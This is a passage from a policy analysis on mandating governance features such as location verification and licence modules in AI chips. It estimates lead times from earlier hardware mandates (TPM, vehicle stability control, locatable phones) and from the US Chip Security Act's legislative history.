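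The MIRI researchers chose 16 partly because smaller groups of chips would be even harder to find. They think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would search using sales records, electricity data, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. They could also buy chips from owners who preferred not to move them.

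Firmware is only a supplementary measure, because owners can refuse an update. The draft proposes bundling location tracking with security and performance patches to make refusal less attractive.

The plan allows for better hardware later. The MIRI researchers expect secure features to take two to five years to develop. They think retrofitting old chips could then take one to two years, provided governments were already tracking them. The search for existing chips could happen during that development, so technicians would know where to go once the devices were ready.

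## How long earlier hardware mandates took to cover their installed base

At today's growth rate, a feature in new AI chips should spread faster than the hardware in three earlier mandates did. The slower US mobile carriers took about five to six years from the first locatable phones to get such phones to 95% of their customers. A security chip that Microsoft required in new PCs was working in about half of office computers after five years. Stability control reached 80% of American vehicles in 2023, 12 years after it became compulsory in new cars. All three cases involved delays that the coverage formula leaves out, such as parts that nobody had switched on.

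### The security chip in personal computers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that stores cryptographic keys and helps check that nobody has tampered with a computer's software. Microsoft required version 2.0 in new Windows machines from July 2016. When it made the TPM a requirement for Windows 11 in October 2021, many owners already had one.

Lansweeper, which makes software for keeping inventories of office equipment, found that 55% of the workstations it checked could not upgrade to Windows 11 at its launch, according to BetaNews' *Over half of enterprise workstations can't run Windows 11*. That figure is a poor measure of TPM coverage, because the upgrade also depended on the processor and memory. On the TPM test alone, about 53% of machines passed and 19% failed. Lansweeper counted the other 28% separately, probably because its software could find no active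 TPM in them.

Some of the workstations that failed the TPM 2.0 check would have lacked the chip, while others had it switched off. An automatic upgrade to Windows 11 requires the TPM to be enabled, according to CRN's *Windows 11 Requirements Too High For Most Workstations*. The share of workstations with a TPM 2.0 was therefore between 53%, if none of the failing machines had the chip, and 81%, if all of them did.

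The processor was the bigger obstacle. According to Neowin's *Survey shows nearly half the systems still not ready for Windows 11*, only 44.4% of machines had a suitable one in 2021, almost exactly the share that could upgrade. At least 8% of workstations therefore had a working TPM 2.0 but an unsuitable processor.

| Date | Years since the 2016 rule | Working TPM 2.0 | Suitable processor | Able to upgrade |
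|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 5 | About 53% | 44% | 45% |
| October 2022 | 6 | About 65% | 57% | Under 58% |
| October 2023 | 7 | – | – | 68% |

The 2022 TPM figure adds the rise of about 12 percentage points reported in BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test*. The 2023 figure comes from Dochy (2023), in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?*

Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2025) reported that a month earlier, Windows 11 was well ahead of Windows 10 across more than 8 million devices. This measures how many machines had upgraded, rather than how many could. The share of workstations unable to upgrade had fallen by about a quarter in each of the two years to October 2023. If it kept falling at that rate, about 81% could upgrade when support ended, nine years after the rule for new machines.

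Only 2.35% of physical servers passed the test for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in 2022, and virtual machines almost never had a TPM. According to BornCity, this did not surprise Lansweeper, because Windows had never required a TPM on these machines. A mandate for AI chips would need to name the data-centre equipment it covers, since requiring a feature in one kind of computer may do little to spread it to another.

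### Stability control in cars

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Carmakers introduced it in 1995 models, so the technology was mature when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mandated it in April 2007. The requirement applied fully to light vehicles built from 1 September 2011 (Webb, 2025, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*).

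The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) is the best record of what followed. It combines insurers' data on vehicle features with registration data. The 2014 figure below is a government estimate reported in The Day's *Electronic stability control saved more than 4,100 lives between 2010 and 2014* (2016).

| Year | Registered vehicles with stability control | Years from the compliance date |
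|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7% | 7 before |
| 2014 | 39% | 3 after |
| 2023 | 80% | 12 after |
| 2034 (forecast) | 95% | 23 after |

The institute's figures include vehicles on which stability control was optional, so they somewhat overstate how many had it. In 2004 it was standard on 2% of registered vehicles and optional on another 5%. The 2014 figure includes only vehicles on which it was standard.

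Coverage rose slowly because Americans replace few of their cars each year. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) calculated that even if a feature were standard on every new car from the start, it would take at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet, given about 10 million new cars a year and 240 million registered vehicles. Growth would barely shorten that time, since the institute expects new registrations to rise by only 0.7% a year.

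Owners are also keeping their cars longer. The average American passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, about 10% older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council. The institute had earlier estimated that stability control would reach 95% of vehicles around 2029, 34 years after its introduction, Automotive Fleet reported. The current forecast is five years later.

Stability control coverage reached 80% in 2023 because many carmakers had installed it before the mandate. It was already standard on 23% of new vehicle series in the 2004 model year. If all cars lasted 24 years and none had stability control before September 2011, the formula would put coverage in 2023 at only about 50%.

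Carmakers voluntarily agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on most of their vehicles by 2022. By the 2023 model year it was standard on 78% of new vehicle series, but only about 28% of registered vehicles had it that year. A similar agreement among a few chip designers could get a feature into new chips before a law required it, but it would not speed up the replacement of old ones.

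Replacing the last older vehicles is slow too. Stability control should take 11 years to go from 80% of vehicles to 95%, because some owners keep cars for decades. The earlier calculations for AI chips use a single retirement age for every chip, so they underestimate how long the last few percent would stay in use. Some owners would probably keep chips well beyond six years, especially if those chips could do things that newer ones blocked.

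Partial coverage was still valuable. NHTSA estimated that stability control saved 1,580 lives in 2014, when fewer than two-fifths of vehicles had it as standard. Each equipped car protects its own passengers, whatever other people drive. Location checks for export enforcement are similarly useful on each chip that has them, but a treaty depends much more on broad coverage.

### Locating mobile phones in emergencies

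In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, required mobile carriers to be able to locate emergency callers by October 2001. It expected them to do this with network equipment, for example by comparing a phone's signal at several masts. This was a kind of retrofit, since it worked with phones people already owned.

Phones with GPS then became practical, and the FCC changed its rules to allow them. Because customers would have to upgrade or replace their phones, the FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) let carriers phase these phones in gradually. In return, it required phone-based systems to locate two-thirds of callers within 50 metres, compared with 100 metres for network systems. Carriers using network equipment had to cover all callers in an area within 18 months of a request from its emergency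 call centre.

The schedule for phones began to slip almost immediately. The FCC's *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000) moved most of the dates and replaced a duty to make "reasonable efforts" with a firm target of 95% of phones in use.

| Step | Date set in 1999 | Date set in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatable phones go on sale | March 2001 | October 2001 | Sprint had them in October 2001 and Nextel a year later |
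| Half of new phones are locatable | October 2001 | June 2002 | Many carriers obtained extensions |
| All new digital phones are locatable | October 2002 (95%) | December 2002 | Nextel's deadline moved to December 2004 |
| Phones in use are locatable | December 2004 (efforts towards 100%) | December 2005 (95%) | Three carriers reached 81–89% by the deadline |

Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson had asked for much more time. They did not plan to develop GPS phones until carriers placed firm orders, and might then need 18 months to begin deliveries. The FCC refused a long delay, but its rules bound only the carriers, so it could not make the manufacturers deliver on time.

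Nextel suffered most from this arrangement, because only Motorola made phones for its network. The FCC gave Nextel almost two more years to make all its new phones locatable, but still required 95% of its customers to have a locatable phone by the end of 2005, 13 months after the new-phone deadline.

According to *Sprint, Alltel, USC fined for missed e911 deadline* (2007), Sprint Nextel, formed by a 2005 merger, had reached 81% at the deadline, Alltel 84% and U.S. Cellular 89%. U.S. Cellular needed about eight more months to reach 95%, and Alltel needed 17. Sprint Nextel told RCR Wireless that it had reached about 94.7%, based on a January 2007 study (*FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911*). The FCC announced fines totalling $2.83 million in August 2007.

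Many customers liked their old phones. In the FCC's *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007), carriers said that some rural customers were using powerful analogue phones with better range than the new models, and that other customers didn't want to re-enter their contacts or lose their accessories. The FCC replied that it had told carriers in 1999 not to rely on customers replacing their phones at the normal rate, and had suggested discounts, trade-ins and retrofits.

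Nextel also had a software failure on 18 July 2004, when a hidden defect switched off GPS in about 4.7 million phones and cut the company's share of working locatable phones to zero. Customers could fix the defect themselves by installing a software update. Nextel sent out 2.14 million free update kits and wrote to every affected customer at least twice, but most had still not updated or returned their phones 15 months later, according to the FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007). When Nextel offered some large customers 37,000 free replacement phones, they asked for only 3,095.

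The defect does not fully explain the missed deadline. Sprint Nextel calculated that without the defect it would have reached 88% by the end of 2005, still 7 percentage points short. The FCC also noted that much smaller carriers had tried harder. One in Puerto Rico planned to call every customer with an old phone and offer a free replacement and 100 free minutes a month for three months.

A phone's ability to report its location helped only if the local emergency call centre could receive that information. In October 2003 only 18% of centres could receive precise locations, according to *Telecommunications*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nextgov's *States slow to implement E911* (2006) reported that the centres had no federal deadline of their own. Governance features would also depend on outside systems. A location check needs trusted servers, and a licence module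 needs an authority that can issue licences, so the servers and the authority must be ready when the chips are.

### How the three fleets compare with AI chips

One way to compare the fleets is by the yearly percentage decline in their uncovered share. A drop from 20% to 10% in a year, for example, is a 50% decline.

| Fleet | Period | Uncovered share | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars without stability control | 2023–2034 (forecast) | 20% to 5% | 12% |
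| Office PCs unable to run Windows 11 | 2021–2023 | 55% to 32% | 24% |
| Alltel phones without location | 17 months from the end of 2005 | 16% to 5% | 56% |
| AI chips at 1.3-fold yearly growth | First year of new chips | 100% to 71% | 29% |
| AI chips at 2.5-fold yearly growth | First year of new chips | 100% to 40% | 60% |

The AI rows assume that chips last six years and that every new chip has the feature. At today's growth, AI chips would be slightly ahead of Alltel's phones, whose rollout was under pressure from a missed federal deadline. If growth fell to 1.3-fold a year, AI chips would be closer to office PCs. These comparisons support an estimate that the feature would spread in a few years, rather than the decades that cars need.

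Despite the similarity, cars without stability control become rarer mainly because people scrap them, whereas old AI chips would stay in use and lose share mainly because the total number of chips grows. The speed of diffusion in other industries is therefore little help in estimating how soon the stock of chips without governance features would become small enough for a treaty.

### Lessons for a chip mandate

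Regulators should measure a mandate's coverage by counting working features, since an installed part can be inactive. The TPM survey could not reliably distinguish missing chips from chips that were switched off, and Nextel's phones still contained GPS after the defect disabled it. For AI chips, regulators could check for a fresh signed reply from each chip instead of relying on sales records. These checks would also quickly reveal whether a firmware fault had disabled the feature across a whole generation of chips.

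Deadlines for hardware mandates need a margin for delay. The FCC's 1999 schedule allowed a little over five years to get locatable phones to all customers, but Alltel took almost eight to reach 95%. Carmakers met the compliance date for stability control more easily, probably because they had been selling the technology for over a decade. A licence module is more like the locatable phone, because nobody has mass-produced one yet and the FCC set its phone deadlines while companies were still developing the technology.

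Ending software support can push owners to upgrade. Windows 11 overtook Windows 10 on office computers as Microsoft prepared to stop supporting the older system. Chip designers could similarly stop updating software for old chips that owners had not retrofitted. This would put less pressure on a government willing to maintain its own software.

AI chips have far fewer owners than these fleets, which is a large advantage. Sprint Nextel had to persuade millions of customers one at a time, whereas five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Regulators could negotiate an installation schedule with each company and check on site that it was being followed.

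These cases differ most from AI chips in how owners viewed the feature. Stability control makes a driver safer, a locatable phone helps rescuers find its owner, and a TPM protects a company's data. Few owners had any reason to attack the feature, and most of the resistance came from people who did not bother to upgrade. A limit on AI training would take something valuable from the owner, so Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, which users defeated, is a better precedent.

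Resistance would also make coverage harder to measure. Carriers knew which phones their customers used, and American states register cars, but a government that wanted to keep chips outside a treaty would try to leave them off the register. Reported coverage could then reach 95% while the most important chips remained uncounted.

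## How early a mandate must pass

Suppose a government wants an integrated feature in 80% of the world's AI computing power by January 2033. If its agency takes two years to write the requirement, chipmakers take three to design the feature, and the new chips take two and a half to reach that share, the total lead time is 7.5 years, so the law had to pass by July 2025. The lead time could be as short as 3.8 years if every step went quickly, or as long as 12.8 if every step went slowly.

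The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip smuggling, is the best guide to the legal stage. Its main deadlines doubled within about two months of its introduction in May 2025, and it was still not law in early December 2026.

### How the Chip Security Act's deadlines grew

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The original House text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) and the Senate version (U.S. Congress website) both gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0, according to the bill tracker The Lobby News (*Chip Security Act*, 2025).

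| Duty | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Deadline if the March text became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require basic mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Make companies report diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | Up to 2 years after the assessment, if Commerce chooses | December 2030 |

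The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) already included the longer deadlines in a July 2025 draft. A June 2026 amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept the one-year deadline for basic mechanisms.

The committee also loosened the duties. The May 2025 text called for location verification, but the committee's version accepts any mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, so periodic audits would be enough. As Rehman points out, the committee also changed "shall" to "may" for the stronger mechanisms, so Commerce could finish its assessment and then require nothing.

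Even the scope of that assessment seems to have narrowed. Edits marked in the July 2025 draft appear to remove three topics from the list Commerce had to study: preventing tampering, verifying workloads and changing how illegally acquired chips function. These are the functions a treaty would need most.

The one-year deadline applies to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which in practice means retrofits and inspections. An integrated feature would come under the stronger mechanisms. Its legal lead time would be two years if Commerce issued a requirement as soon as the assessment ended, and four years if Commerce used all the time available. The lead time might be just one year under a different law that named the feature and left only technical details to the agency.

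The Act is a better guide to timing than to coverage. It applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, but about 72% of the world's recent AI computing power has ended up in the United States. Even a strict requirement under the Act could therefore cover less than 30% of that computing power, unless chipmakers put the feature in every chip they made. The July 2025 draft also specified that it did not direct Commerce to require off-switches or location hardware inside chips.

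### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Congress was close to passing the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, senior senators planned to add the Act and two other chip bills to the Senate's version, according to an article reposted by Sen. Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). The tech industry opposed all three.

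On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text, both chambers still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it, so the deadlines could still change. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to keep a similar chip measure out of the defence bill.

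By then, the bill had spent almost 19 months in Congress. None of that time counts towards legal lead time, but at 2.5-fold growth a year, the chip stock roughly quadrupled between the bill's introduction and December 2026.

### The dispute over the deadlines

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia had told him the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report.

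Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. When Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds, it said customers could use the tool to verify their chips' locations for government audits. The association's objection is therefore weak for the basic mechanisms, especially since the committee's version would let Commerce accept audits instead. The objection is stronger for tamper-proof hardware, which nobody has yet built into an AI chip at scale.

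Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, fears by contrast that the requirement will come too late to prevent a catastrophe, since basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the extension, and urges Americans to press Commerce to act well before its deadlines, which are only the latest dates the law allows.

The extra six months are a serious drawback because chip shipments are growing so fast. If the stock grew from 50 million H100-equivalents to 125 million during 2027, about 46 million of the new ones would ship in the second half of the year. If the recent split continued, up to 13 million of those would end up outside the United States. A software location check could probably be ready in 180 days, particularly if each company could choose its own method at first.

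Rehman also thinks four years is too long to wait for stronger mechanisms. The two-year assessment could probably be shorter, but chipmakers would need more than the two years after it to build an integrated feature. If they began a three-year design when the assessment ended in December 2028, the first chips would ship in December 2031, a year after the last date for a requirement. Commerce would have to wait, settle for a simpler mechanism or stop exports of chips without the feature.

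### Counting back from the need date

The latest date for passing a law is

latest passage date = need date − (legal lead time + design lead time + diffusion time)

The table below assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends and that the goal is to cover 80% of the world's AI computing power.

| Case | Law + design + diffusion (years) | Needed by January 2030 | Needed by January 2033 | Needed by January 2040 |
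|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | March 2026 | March 2029 | March 2036 |
| Middle | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | July 2022 | July 2025 | July 2032 |
| Slow | 4 + 4 + 4.8 = 12.8 | March 2017 | March 2020 | March 2027 |

The fast case assumes the shortest published design time, 2.5-fold growth in shipments, and an instant changeover to the new chips. The slow case assumes that the process takes all the time the Chip Security Act allows, the longest design time in Petrie and Aarne's range, and flat shipments. Neither is likely, because each would require all three steps to go unusually well or unusually badly. The middle case assumes that shipments keep growing at today's rate, with a gradual changeover and installation delays.

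Even a law passed now would be too late to reach 80% by January 2030 in any of these cases. A law passed in January 2027 would reach that level in October 2030 in the fast case, July 2034 in the middle case and October 2039 in the slow case. A government that needed the feature by January 2033 would have to reach 80% a year and a half sooner than in the middle case.

The middle case of 7.5 years leaves no time for missed deadlines. Alltel took almost eight years to roll out locatable mobile phones, instead of the five or so that US regulators had planned. A proportional overrun would stretch the 7.5 years to more than 11, and a law would then have to pass by about mid-2028 for a feature needed by January 2040.

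A higher coverage target also requires the law to pass earlier. At 2.5-fold growth, reaching 95% coverage takes about 1.5 years longer than reaching 80%, which moves each passage date in the middle case to around the start of the previous year. If chips last six years and a treaty had to wait until the old ones were gone, the last step would take about six years instead of 2.5. The total would be 11 years, so the law would have to pass by January 2029 for a treaty body that needed the feature by January 2040. Finding and retrofitting the old chips would be much quicker.

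### If chipmakers start designing when the law passes

If chipmakers begin work as soon as the law passes, the legal and design stages overlap completely and only the longer one affects the total:

total lead time = the longer of legal and design lead time + diffusion time

| Case | Total lead time (years) | Needed by January 2030 | Needed by January 2033 | Needed by January 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
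| Fast | 2.8 | March 2027 | March 2030 | March 2037 |
| Middle | 5.5 | July 2024 | July 2027 | July 2034 |
| Slow | 8.8 | March 2021 | March 2024 | March 2031 |

A need date of January 2033 can still be met in the middle case if a law passes by July 2027. A need date of January 2030 looks possible in the fast case, but only if chipmakers can design the feature in a year. A year might be enough for a change to the circuit board, but Intel took nearly two years to build Spectre and Meltdown fixes into the silicon of its server processors. At that speed, a law would have had to pass by March 2026 to meet the 2030 date.

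Chipmakers can start this early only if they know roughly what the agency will require. A law could help by naming the function and the kind of attacker it must resist, and leaving details such as message formats for later. Under the Chip Security Act, chipmakers would probably not know what to build until the assessment ended, because Commerce would not yet have decided which stronger mechanisms, if any, it wanted. The July 2025 draft did call for a "roadmap for the timely implementation" of any mechanisms Commerce chose. If chipmakers started from that roadmap, the slow case would fall from 12.8 years to 10.8.

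### If firmware is enough

A firmware rule could take effect about two years after a law passed. This allows one year for Commerce to write the rule, six months for the manufacturer to develop a robust update, and six months to test and install it. If the manufacturer developed the update while Commerce wrote the rule, the total would be 18 months.

| Firmware-only rule | Needed by January 2030 | Needed by January 2033 | Needed by January 2040 |
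|---|---|---|---|
| Development waits for the rule (2 years) | January 2028 | January 2031 | January 2038 |
| Development starts when the law passes (1.5 years) | July 2028 | July 2031 | July 2038 |

Firmware is the only realistic way to reach 80% coverage by January 2030, though it would need a lot of cooperation. New chips could leave the factory with the firmware installed. At 2.5-fold growth, those shipped in the first six months would make up about 37% of the world's computing power. Owners would have to update about 68% of the older computing power to bring the total to 80%. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own about that much, so a government could secure most of the needed updates by persuading or ordering them to install the firmware.

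The Chip Security Act would not be enough for this, because most of those companies' chips are in the United States. The Act also might not cover chips already in a foreign data centre while they stayed with the same owner in the same country. A domestic law, or conditions Nvidia set for its customers, could cover more of these companies' chips.

The legal stage can take much less than a year when an agency already has the power to act. In November 2026, Commerce announced a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule took effect three days later, and data centres already above the new limit had until 17 February 2027 to comply (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Officials must have worked on the rule before announcing it, and it required a licence application, not new technology. Even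 so, it shows that Commerce can act in months when the matter is urgent and the requirement is simple.

Deploying protection quickly is of little use if it is too weak, and firmware would not stop a state that had abandoned a treaty.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of the time from development to widespread use range from 2 to 12 years. Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes.

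| Estimate | Development (years) | Spread through the stock (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Not separate | Not separate | 2–5 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 |
| CNAS, as cited by Ansari | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | About 3–7 | About 3–5 | 6–12 |
| Fast to slow case, without the law | 1–4 | 1.8–4.8 | 2.8–8.8 |

Petrie and Aarne's second stage ends when older chips no longer matter for frontier development. Their estimate for this stage may be too long because of where they started counting. Correcting it to 0.7 to 1.9 years would make their total 1.7 to 5.9 years.

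The CNAS figures cover technical work on adequate security but not the wait for a suitable chip. The four-year figure for wide deployment looks cautious at today's rate of shipment growth, but it would be about right for 80% coverage if shipments grew only 1.3-fold a year.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives the longest range because it assumes the most demanding kind of security, full tamper-proofing, for which it allows 3 to 7 years from early 2026. The rest of its total is about 3 to 5 years, not much more than Petrie and Aarne allow for old chips to drop out of frontier development. The two totals therefore differ mostly because they assume different levels of security.

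Adding one to four years for the law gives 4.7 to 11.9 years for Petrie and Aarne and 6.5 to 12 years for CNAS. The upper ends of both ranges are close to the slow case of 12.8 years. This agreement is partly a coincidence, since the slow case is that long because it assumes flat chip shipments, and neither estimate does.

### What would shorten the wait

The legal stage, design and diffusion each account for three years of the difference between the fast and slow cases. Under more plausible limits, the legal stage is the most uncertain. Designing an on-chip feature is unlikely to take less than two years, which narrows the range for design from three years to two. Diffusion would probably take between 2.3 and 3.8 years unless shipments had stopped growing well before the new chips arrived. The legal stage could still take one to four years, or longer if Commerce decided not to act. Legislators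 also have more control over the legal stage than over engineering or chip sales.

A faster agency saves time only when chipmakers are waiting for it. The table below changes one or two parts of the middle case at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Total if each step waits (years) | Total if design starts when the law passes (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Agency takes one year instead of two | 6.5 | 5.5 |
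| Design takes two years instead of three | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Government accepts 60% coverage | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Starting design when the law passes saves two years, more than any other change in the table. With design starting that early, a faster agency makes no difference, and the next gain has to come from shortening the design work. AI could plausibly cut a three-year chip project to about two years, and a ready-made security block might also save some time. A firm date for ending sales of chips without the feature would speed up diffusion by a few months.

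A register of where chips are and who uses them would save time in any programme to retrofit the chips that remain. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep such a register for every exported advanced chip, but would not require one. Rehman wants to make it compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

Building the hardware before the law exists would save the most time. Suppose chipmakers began designing a dormant licence module in July 2027. Chips with the module would first ship in July 2030 and would provide 80% of the world's AI computing power by January 2033. A law to switch the modules on would need only about 18 months' lead time, like any other firmware rule, so it could pass as late as July 2031, six years later than in the original middle case.

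Chipmakers would need an incentive to include a module that no law required. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act suggested that Commerce could process export licences faster for chips with stronger security mechanisms. The chips would also have to require regular signed updates from the day they shipped. Otherwise an owner could refuse the update that switched the module on.

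## Whether a distant need date favours starting early

If dangerous AI arrives later, a governance feature is more likely to be ready in time, but an early start isn't always more urgent. For a feature that takes six years, starting a year sooner is most valuable if the need is likely to arise in about five years, and roughly a third as valuable if the need is probably 35 years away.

### What a year's head start is worth

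A simple illustrative model, not taken from any study, shows why. Suppose a government could start a programme now or a year from now, and the total lead time is *D* years. The programme would be ready after *D* years if started now and after *D* + 1 years if started later. The head start matters only if the need arises between those two dates, because neither start would be soon enough before then, and either would be afterwards.

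Suppose also that the need arises at a constant yearly rate *h*. A rate of 0.05 means a chance of about 5% in each year, provided the need hasn't already arisen. The chance that it holds off for *D* years is e^(−*hD*), and the chance that it then arises within a year is 1 − e^(−*h*). Multiplying the two gives

chance that the head start matters = e^(−*hD*) × (1 − e^(−*h*))

Six years is a reasonable lead time to try, since the middle case came to 5.5 years with an early start on design and 7.5 years without one. At a rate of 0.05 per year, the need has a 74% chance of not arising in the first six years. If it hasn't arisen by then, it has a 4.9% chance of arising in the seventh, so the overall chance that it first arises in the seventh year is 3.6%.

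| Yearly rate *h* | Median wait (years) | Chance that a programme started now is ready in time | Chance that a one-year head start matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 30% | 5.5% |
| 0.15 | 4.6 | 41% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 74% | 3.6% |
| 0.02 | 35 | 89% | 1.8% |

If the median wait were 1.4 years, the need would almost always arise before either programme had finished, and if it were 35 years, both would usually finish long before the need arose. The head start matters most when the average wait is close to the lead time, or more exactly when *h* is the natural logarithm of (*D* + 1) ÷ *D*. For a six-year lead time, this means an average wait of 6.5 years and a median of 4.5. The average is longer because a few very long waits pull it up.

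### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is that a late feature may still be useful. Smugglers are already moving chips to China, so the need date for location checks has passed, and each year saved in building them adds a year of better enforcement. The same would be true if AI became dangerous in year three and stayed dangerous. In the model, the chance that the need has arisen by year six is 95% if the median wait for it is 1.4 years and 11% if the median wait is 35 years. If late features still help, haste is more valuable the sooner the need is likely to arise. The value of haste falls at short waits only for harm that a late feature can't reduce.

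A constant rate also implies that nobody can predict when the need will arise. A distant date favours waiting much more if people can predict it. Suppose experts were sure that the need would arise between January 2037 and January 2047, with every year equally likely. A six-year programme could then start as late as January 2031 and still be sure to finish in time. Each further year of delay would lower the chance of finishing in time by 10 percentage points.

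A programme that starts later might also be faster. AI could plausibly cut a three-year chip project to about two, so a government that waited a year for better design tools might finish at the same time as one that started right away.

On the other hand, having a feature available may create a use for it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates about a 15% chance that the United States and China sign a treaty involving such features by 2030, and about a 30% chance of a treaty if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. These numbers are mostly intuition, according to the essay. But governments are more likely to agree on limits they can check, and the model does not count this as a benefit of starting early.

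### Chips from the building boom

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers may still be using the data centres of 2025–2030 when transformative AI arrives. That is one reason to hurry even if the need is distant, because a feature that isn't ready in time for that building boom would then be missing from the chips developers rely on.

No integrated feature can meet the target of large-scale deployment by 2027, because a new chip takes about three years. But the feature could still be in much of the hardware shipped during the boom. Suppose chipmakers started in January 2027 and shipped the first chips in January 2030. If the world's AI computing power grew 2.5-fold that year, the year's shipments would make up 60% of the total by December. If chipmakers started a year later and the boom ended in 2030, the first chips with the feature would ship after it was over.

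The objection is that chips don't last long. Most chips probably stay in service for three to six years, and by Petrie and Aarne's own estimate an old generation stops being useful for frontier development in under four years. Most chips bought in 2030 would be retired by 2036, so they would matter little for a need date of 2040. How fast they lose importance before then depends on investment. The table assumes 2.5-fold yearly growth until the end of 2030 and a six-year chip life.

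| Shipments after 2030 | Boom chips' share of computing power at the end of 2031 | End of 2033 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5-fold | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Shipments stay at the 2030 level | 52% | 25% | 12% |
| Shipments halve, then stay flat | 68% | 41% | 21% |

The building-boom argument is therefore much stronger if the boom ends in a slump. Petrie and Aarne consider a slowdown after 2030 possible, because AI would by then need a significant share of the world's electricity production. A slump would also tend to delay dangerous AI, since less investment would probably mean slower progress. A government that expects a long wait because of a slump should worry more about chips made during the boom than a government that expects investment to continue.

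Data centres last longer than the chips inside them, so one designed with space for tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and inspectors could make several generations of chips easier to monitor. Leaving that space is also quicker than redesigning a chip, so data centre design is the part of the AI boom that a government could most easily influence now.

### Whether chip production will stay concentrated

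A mandate is practical because a few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips. Ansari expects this advantage to fade as manufacturing spreads, algorithms improve and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. Ansari estimates that the window for hardware governance will close in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. In the middle case, a law passed in January 2027 would reach 80% coverage in July 2034, between those dates. A law passed two years later would reach it in July 2036, around the time the window closes in the optimistic scenario.

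These dates come from scenarios, not from a measured trend. Ansari also cites conflicting assessments of China. One describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another reports that Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that production, at least, is still highly concentrated.

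The shift in manufacturing is a stronger reason to hurry than the other two trends, because American legislators lose the power to impose a feature once manufacturing spreads. Better algorithms and decentralised training make the feature itself less useful, even if it was introduced early.

A very distant need date further weakens the argument for starting early. Chips that shipped in 2034 would be out of use by 2045, so a mandate would have to bind whoever was making chips in the early 2040s. Early action would then help only if it created something that outlasted the chips, such as an international standard that new manufacturers also had to meet.

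Acting early could even shorten the window. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that buyers will turn to suppliers in Europe, Israel or elsewhere if American chips come with American enforcement tools. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because of American control over its software. It also cites China's internet regulator summoning Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while lax ones let smuggling continue.

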